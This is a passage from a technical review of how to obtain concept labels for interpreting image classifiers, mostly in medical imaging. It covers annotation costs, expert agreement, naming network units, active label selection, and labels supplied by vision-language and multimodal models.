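Suppose an analyst wants 125 positive examples of each of 32 concepts. Readers label all the concepts in one pass over randomly chosen images, taking 46.2 seconds per image.

```
Rarest concept in 5% of images:
    N = 125 / 0.05 = 2,500 images
    2,500 × 46.2 s = 115,500 s = 32 hours per reader

Rarest concept in 0.5% of images:
    N = 125 / 0.005 = 25,000 images
    25,000 × 46.2 s = 1,155,000 s = 321 hours per reader
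```

The next table gives the cost with three readers per image. The assumptions are an expert rate of 100 dollars, 40 expert hours to define the vocabulary, an expert's decision on 6% of all judgements (the disagreement rate in *SkinCon*), and 10 seconds per decision.

| Item | Rarest concept at 5% | Rarest concept at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers at 12 dollars an hour | $1,155 | $11,550 |
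| Three readers at 100 dollars an hour | $9,625 | $96,250 |
| Vocabulary | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Settling disagreements | $1,333 | $13,333 |
| Total with lay readers | $6,488 | $28,883 |
| Total with expert readers | $14,958 | $113,583 |

With lay readers, the expert's share is more than half of the total in both columns. So hiring cheaper readers saves less than the difference in hourly rates suggests, even if they can do the work.

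The true cost could be higher for several reasons. The calculation assumes that readers recognise every positive example, but the lay participants missed many. It also gives 125 positives only on average. To be 95% sure of finding that many for one concept, readers would need to view about 16% more images. Using 1,000 positives per concept to get a more stable direction would multiply the cost of labelling and handling disagreements by eight.

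Time can limit a labelling project more than budget does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* limited each expert to 30 images a day to prevent fatigue. At that pace, three readers who each view all the images would need about 83 working days for 2,500 images and 833 for 25,000. The experts' tasks included writing questions and answers, so simple yes-or-no labelling could probably go faster. Dividing the images among more people would also shorten the project without changing the number of paid hours.

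Only images that show a concept need outlines, which limits how much dense labels add to the total. The example has 32 × 125 = 4,000 such images. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) quotes crowd prices of 1.2 cents for an image label and 3.6 cents for a bounding box, so 4,000 boxes would cost 144 dollars. Outlines take longer than boxes. At an assumed one minute each, which a short trial should check, 4,000 outlines would take 67 hours. That is twice the time one reader spends on 2,500 images, but a fifth of the time for 25,000. For rare concepts, finding the images therefore takes longer than outlining them.

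### The rarest concept drives the bill

A single concept that appears in 0.5% of images raises the cost from the first column to the second, even if the other 31 appear in at least 5%. Readers would then spend nine tenths of their time on images needed only for that concept.

Such low base rates are common. At the rates Ramaswamy and colleagues give for dogs, finding 125 images with a dog would take 25,000 images like those in ADE20k but only about 1,040 like those in Pascal. The Fitzpatrick 17k images in *SkinCon* were a random sample, except that unsuitable ones were removed. More than half of the 48 concepts appeared in less than about 1.5% of these images, and finding 125 examples of a concept at that rate takes about 8,000 images.

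The analyst can avoid much of this cost by having readers look for the rare concept alone after a first pass over 2,500 images. Extending the straight line for labelling times to a list of one concept gives an estimate of 9 seconds per image instead of 46.2.

Class labels can narrow the search further. Suppose the rare concept occurs in only one class, which makes up 2% of the images, and a quarter of the images in that class show it. The base rate is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% overall but 25% within the class, so 500 images from that class should contain about 125 examples.

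| Plan | Hours per reader | Three readers at $12 | Three readers at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 concepts on 25,000 images | 321 | $11,550 | $96,250 |
| All 32 on 2,500 images, then the rare one alone on the other 22,500 | 88 | $3,180 | $26,500 |
| All 32 on 2,500 images, then the rare one alone on 500 images of one class | 33 | $1,200 | $10,000 |

The last plan costs only 4% more than labelling without the rare concept, and it also supplies 375 images of the same class that lack the concept. The analyst should use these as negative examples, because a detector trained against images of other classes could learn to recognise the class instead of the concept.

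De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a simple form of this selection for traffic signs. They labelled 41 concepts on 200 randomly chosen training images from each of the 43 classes, or 8,600 images in total. Every concept, including symbols that appear on only one type of sign, had at least 146 positive examples. This works when rare concepts belong to particular classes. Class labels do not help find a concept that can appear in any image, such as a scratch on the lens, but an active selection method that picks likely images from the network's activations might.

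For very rare concepts, any labeling plan needs a second check of the images marked positive. If a reader views 25,000 images, of which 125 show the concept, and wrongly marks 1% of the others, there will be 249 false positives, about twice the number of true ones. Checking every marked image again removes most of the false positives and takes about an hour at 9 seconds per image.

The analyst should also remove duplicates before anyone starts labelling. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) applied a published list of near-duplicates to the 3,230 Fitzpatrick 17k images with SkinCon labels, which left 2,217. Nearly a third of the labelling had therefore gone into images that were then removed.

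### Several domains

The cost of labeling several domains depends on how much they can share. The next table extends the example to five domains, with expert readers and a base rate of 5%. It leaves out the cost of disagreements and of the reference sets, which every plan needs.

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| A separate vocabulary and new labels for each domain | $68,125 |
| One shared vocabulary, new labels in each domain | $52,125 |
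| One shared vocabulary, and half of the first domain's concepts pass the reuse test in the other four | $36,542 |
| One shared vocabulary, and all of them pass | $13,625 |

Sharing only the vocabulary saves just 23%, because annotators still have to label images in every domain. If the rarest concept appears in only 0.5% of images, the saving falls to 3%. Reusing half of the 32 concepts reduces labelling time per image in the other domains by about 40%, since going through the remaining 16 takes 27.5 seconds, or 60% of the time for all 32.

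A shared vocabulary also lets researchers combine datasets made by different people, as Wermelinger and colleagues did for SkinLex. Agreeing on terms before labelling starts would make this easier, and groups working on related domains could then divide the search for rare concepts.

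## Getting concept labels from domain experts

An analyst who orders new labels has to decide which words the experts will use, what they will look at, which items they will see first, and what to do when they disagree.

### Taking the vocabulary from the field

Many specialist fields already have standard terms for describing images. For example, radiologists report mammograms using BI-RADS, an American College of Radiology standard with terms for masses and their edges, calcifications, breast composition and associated features. Standard terms save the analyst from inventing definitions and make datasets easier to merge. Wermelinger and colleagues matched some terms in their skin datasets exactly and needed a language model only for free text.

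For *SkinCon*, two dermatologists wrote the list of concepts before they looked at the images. Each proposed terms from the clinical vocabulary, using a standard textbook as a reference, and both had to approve every term. If they had looked through a few hundred images first, they would have seen that many of the terms were too rare to be of much use.

Terms that work in a clinic may also be hard to apply to a photograph. A plaque is a raised area of skin more than 1 cm wide and less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. A photograph taken from above often shows neither the scale nor the height, so two dermatologists who know both definitions can still disagree.

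Other terms are vague to begin with. *Issues in Melanoma Detection* describes medical students who learned to label skin images from textbooks and online tutorials. Each had a different idea of an "atypical network", and their agreement was low at first. The study notes that reference images might have helped. Differences between the students' screens also made colours harder to judge. An analyst should give readers a few example images for each concept, including some that narrowly fail to qualify, and have everyone use similar display settings.

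### Labelling images

The most direct approach is to show experts an image and ask which concepts it contains. In *SkinCon*, the labelling screen grouped 48 terms by the form of the lesion, changes in texture, other aspects of shape, and colour. One dermatologist ticked the terms that applied, or marked a poor image "Do not use".

Agreement with two independent dermatologists was 94% overall, with 92% on the images from Fitzpatrick 17k and 94% on those from the second collection. Image quality may explain the slightly lower agreement on the Fitzpatrick images, which came from online atlases, while a dermatologist had checked every image in the second collection.

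Cohen's kappa is a better measure than raw agreement when most concepts are absent from most images, because it subtracts the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In *SkinCon*, an image has on average 3.35 of the 48 concepts, so a reader ticks about 7% of the boxes. Two readers who each ticked 7% at random would agree on 0.07² + 0.93² = 87% of the boxes. If the 94% agreement covers all the boxes, kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.54, a much weaker result than 94% suggests. This figure pools all the concepts, so some must be more reliable and others less.

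### Reusing outlines that experts have already drawn

Some medical collections already contain outlines that experts drew for another purpose. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, used the outlines in BraTS, a collection of brain scans, as concept labels for Network Dissection. They studied three networks that mark tumours in the scans, and in each they found filters that matched the whole tumour or one of its regions, such as the edema (swelling) around it.

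Parts of the procedure made a match more likely. Natekar and colleagues kept the top 1% of activations, instead of the usual 0.5%, because this gave the best results both by eye and in overlap with the outlines. They also removed small specks from each filter's mask and kept only the largest connected area. More importantly, they had trained the networks to draw the outlined regions, so finding no filters for them would have been surprising. They also report filters for white and grey matter, which the networks had not learned to mark. BraTS has no outlines for these tissues, so they could judge those filters only by eye.

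The same outlines would be more informative for a classifier that predicts something else, such as how aggressive a tumour is. They could show, without any new labelling, whether the classifier relies on the swelling or the tumour core.

Written reports can help turn existing outlines into concept labels. DDSM, a public collection of 2,500 mammography studies, contains lesion outlines and descriptions in BI-RADS keywords. If the description of a mass includes "spiculated", an analyst could use the outline as a dense label for "spiculated mass". The label would be coarse, since the outline does not separate the thin lines at the edge from the rest of the mass.

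### Naming the units of a network

Experts can also label the network's units directly. The analyst shows them the image patches that activate a unit most strongly, and they say what the patches have in common. They review far fewer items than they would when annotating a dataset, and they can name features that no existing vocabulary contains.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, did this for a ResNet-152 that sorts mammogram patches into normal, benign and malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many for experts to inspect. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated each unit's influence on a decision:

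```
influence = (unit's highest activation in the image) × (unit's weight for the class)
```

For each of the three classes, they selected the 20 units that were most often influential, 60 in total. These made up 59% of the top eight units per image for the normal class, 70% for benign and 76% for malignant.

A radiologist and a medical physicist specialising in mammography examined the 60 units. For each unit they saw dozens of patches and could view the mammogram each patch came from. At least one of them recognised a medical phenomenon in 45 units. The names they gave included "spiculation", "benign vascular calcifications" and "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins". Wu and colleagues do not report how often both experts gave a unit the same name, so the two agreed on at most 45 units.

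The influence formula probably favours small, intense findings. A ResNet averages each unit's activations over the grid before applying the class weights, but the formula uses the highest activation. For example, two units on a 7 by 7 grid might have the same weight, one with an activation of 10 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, and the other with an activation of 2 everywhere. The formula scores the first unit five times as high as the second, although its average activation is 10/49, or about 0.2, a tenth of the second's. Multiplying the weight by the average activation would give each unit's true contribution to the class score.

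Wu and colleagues then used the names to explain individual mammograms and compared the explanations with the radiologists' reports. The average similarity between the words of the two texts was 0.627 for the most influential unit. This score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two phrases about breast tissue contain related words. Comparing the explanations with other patients' reports would have provided a baseline.

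The companion study *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018) shows more clearly what can go wrong. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist looked at units from four networks, and the study compared the names of 134 units with BI-RADS. Many units seemed to detect a single known phenomenon. Others had no clear connection with breast cancer, and some responded to mixtures, such as masses together with calcifications. One unit detected the pectoral muscle, for which the comparison found no BI-RADS category. The three experts also co-wrote the study, which may have made them more inclined to find meaningful patterns.

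Experts can easily misname a unit that responds to more than one thing if they see only the top patches. If the unit responds strongly to masses and slightly less strongly to calcifications, all the top patches may show masses. Including patches with moderate activations would help them notice both. If two experts give the same unit different names, it may respond to both things.

### Naming units during ordinary work

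*DeepMiner* requires experts to name the units before anyone can use the explanations. Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, thought this impractical in a clinic and designed a system that gradually collects names while radiologists read mammograms. They had people name the units because automatic naming would need densely labelled images, which are generally unavailable in medicine.

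Their classifier is a VGG16 that distinguishes possibly malignant patches from others, with an AUC of 0.943 on test images. When the radiologist opens a patch, the system shows where the classifier's most active unit responds. The radiologist can also draw a region that seems important, and the system highlights the units in the last convolutional layer whose activation maps overlap that region with an IoU above 0.2. After looking at the images that activate these units most strongly, the radiologist can name several units at once, using an existing name or a new one. For later patches, the system shows how active the units under each name are and how well they match the region the radiologist draws.

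How the radiologist draws the region affects which units the system highlights. Suppose that a round mass has a radius of 100 pixels and a unit responds to a rim 10 pixels wide just inside its edge. If the radiologist outlines the whole mass, the overlap is:

```
IoU = (100² − 90²) / 100² = 0.19
```

The system would not highlight a unit that detects the edge of a mass, although this is one of the signs that units in *DeepMiner* detected. Radiologists would therefore have to outline the sign itself rather than the whole lesion.

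Lu and Perer acknowledge that the system lacks extensive evaluation. They report no trial with radiologists, so it is unknown how many units radiologists would name in a working week, whether the names would be correct, or whether the naming would slow them down. Because they would name units only when needed for a case, units for rare findings could stay unnamed for a long time.

The three kinds of label compare as follows.

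| What the expert labels | Usable for another classifier in the domain | Typical error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes | Experts read a vague term differently, or mark what they expect | Low kappa; different marks when they don't know the diagnosis |
| Outlines drawn for another purpose | Yes | The outlines leave out other things the network responds to | Strong activations outside every outline |
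| Units | No | The name covers only part of what the unit responds to | Different names from different experts; patches with weaker activations that do not fit the name |

Naming units is a good choice for a quick look at a single network. If the classifier will be retrained, labelling images is probably better, because experts would otherwise have to name the units of each new network.

### Choosing what to label first

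Experts can label only part of a large collection, and some labels may improve a detector more than others. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model to choose which labels to request. They represent each image as a vector from a pretrained vision model (CLIP or DINO). For each concept, a Gaussian process uses the labelled images to estimate whether the concept is present in other images, and how certain that estimate is.

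The estimate relies on the similarity between two image vectors z and z′:

```
K(z, z′) = α² exp( −|z − z′|² / (2ρ²) )
```

Here α² is the variance before any labels are known, and ρ sets how far a label's influence reaches. In the simplest case, with one labelled image and no noise, the share of the original variance that remains at distance d from that image is 1 − exp(−d²/ρ²). This is 22% at half of ρ, 63% at ρ and 98% at twice ρ. Uncertainty is therefore highest for images far from any labelled example.

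The procedure begins with experts labelling every concept on 40 randomly chosen images. Each round then adds 95 more random images, and experts label only the image-concept pairs where the model is most uncertain. On CelebA, with 39 concepts, 95 images give 3,705 pairs. Experts label 2,340 of these, as many as in 60 fully labelled images. After five rounds, they have labelled the equivalent of 340 full images.

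The next table compares this with random selection, using the F1 score for concepts, which combines precision and recall. The last column gives the score of an ordinary concept bottleneck model that had all the labels.

| Dataset | Share of labels used | CLIP, chosen | CLIP, random | DINO, chosen | DINO, random | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects) | 0.71% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
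| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 4.8% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

At the final budget, Debole and colleagues' results hardly support their claim that using uncertainty to choose what to label makes larger improvements more likely. With CLIP, this was 1 to 3 points better than the other strategy on all four datasets, but with DINO it was 2 to 4 points worse on three and no better on the fourth. Both strategies used the same number of labels, so the comparison does not show how many labels choosing by uncertainty saves.

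Selection may even take slightly longer. At the reading times Ramaswamy and colleagues measured, labelling 60 images with all 39 concepts would take about 55 minutes. Spreading the same number of labels over 95 images would take about 59 minutes, because readers need time to take in each new image.

The larger saving comes from using a pretrained model. On Derma, 340 images' worth of labels gave scores about as good as, or better than, those of a bottleneck model trained on all 7,000 images. The same was true on CUB (4,800 training images) with DINO. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the scores stayed at least 8 points below those with full labels. The Derma result is also less relevant to clinical signs than it looks, because its seven "concepts" are diagnoses (types of lesion). With DINO, a linear detector trained on equally few labels did at least as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma.

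An analyst could start with random images and try uncertainty-based selection in a later batch to see if it helps. Either way, the reference set should be a separate random sample, because images chosen for being difficult would bias estimates of how common the concepts are and how well the detectors work.

### Spreading a few labels over many images

Another way to use fewer labels is to guess the missing ones. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) find the labelled images whose features are most similar to those of each unlabelled image, then average their concept labels, weighting each image by the inverse of its distance. If the three nearest images are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their weights are in the ratio 10 : 5 : 2.5. If only the first and third show the concept, the guessed label is 12.5/17.5 = 0.71.

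A model trained only on these guesses can learn to predict a concept from the wrong part of an image. Hu and colleagues therefore derive a second guess from how closely each position in the image matches the model's representation of the concept, and train the model to make the two guesses agree.

The table compares their model, with 10% of the images labelled, with the better of two models trained on all the labels.

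| Dataset | Concept accuracy, 10% labelled | Concept accuracy, all labelled | Errors compared with full labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.9% | 96.4% | 2.5 times as many |
| AwA2 | 96.5% | 96.5% | The same |
| WBCAtt | 94.0% | 95.3% | 1.3 times as many |
| Derm7pt | 73.7% | 77.2% | 1.2 times as many |

The CUB result is weaker than it looks, because only about a fifth of CUB's attribute values are "present", and a model that always answered "absent" would be about 80% accurate. The AwA2 result is easy to achieve, because all images of a class have the same concept labels and the method knows the class of every training image. A person could label one image per class and copy its labels to the rest.

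On WBCAtt, one labelled cell from each of the five cell types gave 91.5% accuracy. This suggests that the cell type largely determines the attributes, or that a few values are very common. Either way, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model can recognise an unusual cell. The Derm7pt result is the most relevant to a new medical domain, and more than a fifth of its concept values were wrong even with full labelling.

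The guesses also depend on the features that define "similar". Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, argue that Hu and colleagues' method works less well on clinical images because it takes these features from a network trained on ImageNet. Their method selects the nearest labelled images, then refines the features with a trainable layer that combines similar positions within an image. It uses the refined features to decide how much each neighbour's labels count. A simpler option is to use the activations of the classifier under study, which was already trained on images from the target domain. An analyst can test any of these methods by hiding some of the expert labels and checking how well the method recovers them, separately for present and absent concepts.

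### When experts disagree, and when they agree on the wrong answer

The analyst should run a small pilot to find disagreements before the experts label the whole collection. Several experts label the same images independently, and the analyst calculates kappa for each concept. If kappa is low, the analyst should define the concept more clearly, choose better example images, or use a different concept.

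Merging similar concepts is one way to handle disagreement between experts. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, 20 experts labelled 248 images of skin lesions with 31 detailed features. They agreed so little that the researchers merged the features into six broad ones: dots, globules, lines, network structures, regression structures and vessels.

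Merging labels can hide a distinction that the explanation needs. In the skin models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a typical pigment network counted towards "benign" and an atypical one towards "malignant". A single concept for all network structures would combine these opposite effects and might appear to have no effect. The analyst should therefore keep the detailed labels as well as the merged ones, and record who gave each answer. An experienced reader can then settle disputed cases, and the analyst can leave images that are still disputed out of the detector's training data.

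Experts can agree closely and still all make the same errors. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* compared *SkinCon* labels on light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that the labeller marked erythema (redness) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin. If half of the light-skin images of a disease had the label, about 15% of the dark-skin images would have it. The labeller marked darker patches (odds ratio 6.2) and lighter patches (4.5) more often on dark skin, while two signs that do not depend on colour showed no clear difference.

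The gap in erythema most plausibly arises because redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet or dusky. A search of dermatologists' captions for erythema that the labels had missed could not confirm this, because there were too few suitable images and the caption writers had seen the same photographs. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, since pigment changes after inflammation are more common in darker skin.

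A concept model trained on these labels learned the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema on new images. Three automatic methods for finding label errors were also poor at detecting images whose captions mentioned erythema although *SkinCon* marked it absent, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65. Using only how often *SkinCon* marks erythema in each disease gave an AUC of 0.72. That comparison may favour the simple method, because the caption writers might also have mentioned redness when they expected it. Still, an analyst should not rely on software to find errors that the model has already learned.

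Comparing how often experts mark each concept across groups of images, such as different skin tones, hospitals or scanner types, can reveal such patterns, as long as the images share a diagnosis. The written definition of each colour sign should describe how it looks on both dark and light skin.

Knowing the diagnosis can also influence what experts mark. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 14 dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The researchers told them the correct diagnosis so that no images would be lost to misdiagnosis, and asked them to select the features that explained it. An expert explaining why a lesion is a melanoma will probably look harder for signs of melanoma than for signs against it. A detector trained on such labels to recognize a particular sign could learn to predict the diagnosis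 instead.

To check whether experts who knew the diagnosis marked signs because they expected them, the analyst can have other experts label a sample of the same images without knowing the diagnosis. If the second group marks a sign in 60% of the melanomas and the first group marked it in 80%, the first group may have marked what it expected, or the second group may have missed faint signs. Asking the first group to point to the sign in each disputed image can help decide between these explanations.

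## Using pretrained models to supply labels or concept images

Labelling is expensive because it takes experts' time, so researchers have tried to replace some of that time with models pretrained on large collections of images and text. Such a model can mark the pixels that show a concept, score how well a phrase fits an image, answer whether a concept is present, or generate images of the concept. All of these methods still require some human work.

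| Pretrained model | What it supplies | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation model or object detector | Dense labels or boxes | Labels for training that model, if none exists for the domain |
| Vision-language model | A score for every phrase on every image | A list of phrases and unlabelled target images |
| Multimodal language model | A yes or no for each concept and image | A check of the concept names and of a sample of the answers |
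| Image generator | Concept images | A description of each concept that the generator can draw |

### Segmentation models and object detectors

A segmentation model assigns every pixel of an image to a category, such as wall or sofa. The second version of Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2020) takes its concept masks from a segmentation model instead of human annotators, so the analyst can use unlabelled images, including images from the target domain. But Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that somebody must still label pixels to train the segmentation model, and that the method can find only the concepts this model has learned. A segmentation model for rooms and streets has no category for a spiculated mass, so an analyst working with mammograms would have to train a new one, which would take the same dense labels that the method was meant to avoid. The method makes more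 sense where a suitable model already exists, as it may for land cover in satellite images.

Open-vocabulary models look for whatever matches a phrase the user types, so they are not limited to a fixed list of categories. GroundingDINO, one such model, draws boxes around matching objects. A 2024 method called VLG-CBM uses a language model to propose concepts for each class, then uses GroundingDINO to label a concept bottleneck model's training images with those concepts.

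VLG-CBM is very accurate, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows that this accuracy is not evidence that its concepts are meaningful. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned it. If "red crown" can be positive for only one species, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. When random phrases such as "bird pizza" replaced the concepts, the bird model still matched the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two phrases per prediction. An analyst should therefore have the labelling model look for each concept in images of all classes, without telling it the class.

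Accuracy dropped in a version of VLG-CBM that did this, and the concepts were hard to predict. The concept predictions had an average AUC of 62.0% for birds and 73.4% for skin lesions, measured against GroundingDINO's own labels on test images. The model classified one melanoma correctly, but the concept that contributed most was "cancer", which does not explain the prediction.

### Scoring phrases against images

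A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. The best-known example, CLIP, has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so the dot product of an image vector and a phrase vector measures how well the phrase fits the image.

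CLIP-Dissect uses these scores to name the units of a network without any concept labels. The analyst supplies N unlabelled images and M phrases, and CLIP fills in a matrix with one row per image and one column per phrase:

P_ij = I_i · T_j

Here I_i is the vector of image i and T_j is the vector of phrase j. Each column contains scores for how strongly one phrase fits each image. The analyst runs the same images through the classifier and averages each unit's activation map into one number per image. The unit gets the phrase whose column best matches its N averages.

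Oikarinen and Weng found that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare the two lists, probably because images that barely activate the unit have too much influence. A better score looks at the set B of images that activate the unit most:

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

The first term multiplies phrase t's probabilities for the individual images in B, so it is high if t fits all of them. The second term penalises phrases that fit almost any image, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example below, images 1 and 2 activate the unit strongly, and p(t) is the phrase's average probability over all four images.

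| | "striped" | "animal" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (strong activation) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Image 2 (strong activation) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Image 3 (weak activation) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Image 4 (weak activation) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Product over images 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Average over all images | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Product divided by average | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

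With λ = 1, the method chooses the phrase with the highest ratio. It names the unit "striped" because "animal", although it fits the two images better, fits the other images just as well. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a version that gives each image a probability of belonging to B, instead of treating it as either in or out.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the names on the last layer of a network, where each unit's correct name is known because it stands for a class. For 267 scene classes whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58.1% of the units, against 43.8% for Network Dissection with human labels. This is an easy test for CLIP, since the classes have everyday names. Among 500 randomly chosen units, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the names to be a good match. They also warn that the method sometimes gives a unit a name that is too abstract.

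The choice of images and phrases matters even though neither needs labels. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Oikarinen and Weng scored how close the proposed names were in meaning to the correct ones, with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.53 with images from ImageNet, 0.39 with Broden and 0.37 with CIFAR-100. With ImageNet images, cutting the phrase list from 20,000 common words to 3,000 lowered the score to 0.42, and using a list of the exact class names raised it to 0.97. An analyst should therefore use images from the target domain and take the phrases from its experts. Neither step helps if CLIP cannot match the phrases to the right images.

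Label-free concept bottleneck models use the same matrix to build a classifier. As Kuroki and Yamasaki describe them, they learn a function that turns a network's features into concept values, using a vision-language model's scores as a guide. In its simplest form, the value of concept j for image x is

c_j(x) = w_j · f(x)

where f(x) is the network's feature vector. Training adjusts w_j until the values of c_j over all the images follow column j of the matrix. A sparse linear classifier then learns the classes from the concept values. People supply only the class labels, and a language model usually writes the list of concepts.

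Each concept value therefore approximates CLIP's score, including its mistakes. The concept lists can also be poor. For skin lesions, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found that language models generated concepts that no image can show, such as "warm to the touch". With about five concepts per prediction, the label-free model correctly classified 58.1% of the birds and 61.4% of the skin lesions, compared with 76.7% and 79.4% for ordinary networks.

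CLIP's scores apply to whole images, so they are a weak substitute for dense labels. Kuroki and Yamasaki tested this by training a small branch on a classifier's activations to reproduce CLIP's image vector, then tracing each concept score back to the activation maps. With a ResNet50, on average 23% of a map's total strength fell on pixels that people had labelled as the object, and 7% on pixels labelled as the part. CLIP-Dissect reached 20% and 6%. These figures do not mean that most of the links between concepts and maps are wrong, because blurred maps always spill over the edges of small regions, but they are too low to use the maps as outlines.

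### Asking a multimodal model whether a concept is present

The method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, called M-CBM, first finds candidate concepts in the classifier's own activations, as the next section explains. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model that can answer questions about images, then names each candidate after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that do not.

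GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images per concept. Up to 500 activate the candidate strongly. The others do not activate it, and half of these are chosen because they look similar to the strongly activating ones. GPT-4.1 receives 25 images at a time in a 5 by 5 grid, together with the concept's name and a second grid of 25 strongly activating images for reference. It labels each image "present" or "absent".

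Labelling a concept takes about two minutes and costs 14 cents, plus 2 cents for naming, so the 73 concepts found in a skin lesion classifier cost about $12. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time requires 25 times as many calls. The paper calls this impractical for most applications because it would cost $9,250 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts, but the cost is modest in a small domain, at about $256 for the 73 skin concepts.

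The following table compares class accuracy when about five concepts account for at least 95% of each prediction.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept sought in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck model | 58.1% | 61.4% |

M-CBM's concept predictions had an average AUC of 90.0% for birds and 80.6% for skin lesions. But GPT-4.1 also supplied the test labels, so these figures measure only how well the network reproduces GPT-4.1's answers, as the paper acknowledges.

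A separate experiment compared GPT-4.1 with people, using 293 of CUB's bird attributes and 25 images for each.

| How GPT-4.1 saw the images | Agreement with CUB's labels |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25, concept name only | 65.9% |
| Grid of 25, with reference images | 69.5% |
| One at a time, with reference images | 74.0% |

CUB's labels contain many mistakes, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy is probably higher than its agreement with them. If 18.2% of the labels are wrong, as in the samples that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked, and GPT-4.1's errors are independent of the crowd workers' errors, then 69.5% agreement corresponds to 81% accuracy, and 74.0% agreement corresponds to 88% accuracy.

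Overall agreement also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 more often missed attributes or marked absent ones as present. In a related test, it wrongly marked an attribute as present in 19.8% of the ordinary images without it. The paper does not state how many of the images in the main experiment showed the attribute. If half did, the 19.8% and the 69.5% together imply that GPT-4.1 recognised the attribute in about 59% of the images that showed it. If only a fifth did, the share recognised would be about a quarter.

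The related test examined whether bad reference images mislead GPT-4.1. For each attribute, images of a different attribute replaced five of the 25 reference images. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of new images showing that second attribute, a difference of 3.4 points that was not statistically significant. But the test used only 293 such images, so the true difference could be as large as about 8 points. An expert should still look through the reference images, which takes little time.

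GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well label more accurately. Switching to InternVL3.5, an open model, for both naming and labelling lowered the average AUC of the bird concepts from 90.0% to 74.5%, but lowered class accuracy by only 2.3 points. Class accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of machine labels.

### Generating the concept images

Chiaburu and colleagues designed CoProNN so that experts could describe concepts in words and have an image generator illustrate them. They tested it on five species of wild bee that are easy to confuse. An entomologist reduced the differences to three visual concepts: fuzzy orange, fuzzy yellow with black stripes, and smooth shiny dark brown. Stable Diffusion generated a set of images for each concept. To explain a photograph, CoProNN searches the generated images and a set of random ones for the ten nearest to the photograph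 in the classifier's feature space. In the bee test, a concept counted as present if at least four of the ten showed it.

CoProNN scored between 0.74 and 0.99 for the five bee species on the measure used in the animal experiment, where 1 is a perfect explanation. It beat TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition on four of them. It scored 0.78 and 0.76 for the two species that have two concepts each. An explanation that names only one of two correct concepts scores 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and CoProNN predicted only one of the two with confidence.

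According to Chiaburu and colleagues, the prompt "Andrena fulva" would just produce a common honey bee, because the generator has not learned what this species looks like. The entomologist therefore had to describe its colours and textures instead of naming it. That is possible for an orange bee, but it would be much harder for a sign such as "architectural distortion" in a mammogram, where normal tissue is pulled out of shape.

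In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared generated with real images for 41 everyday concepts. They used standard prompts to produce 200 images per concept with each of three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1). They then learned concept directions in four CNNs from the real and the generated images.

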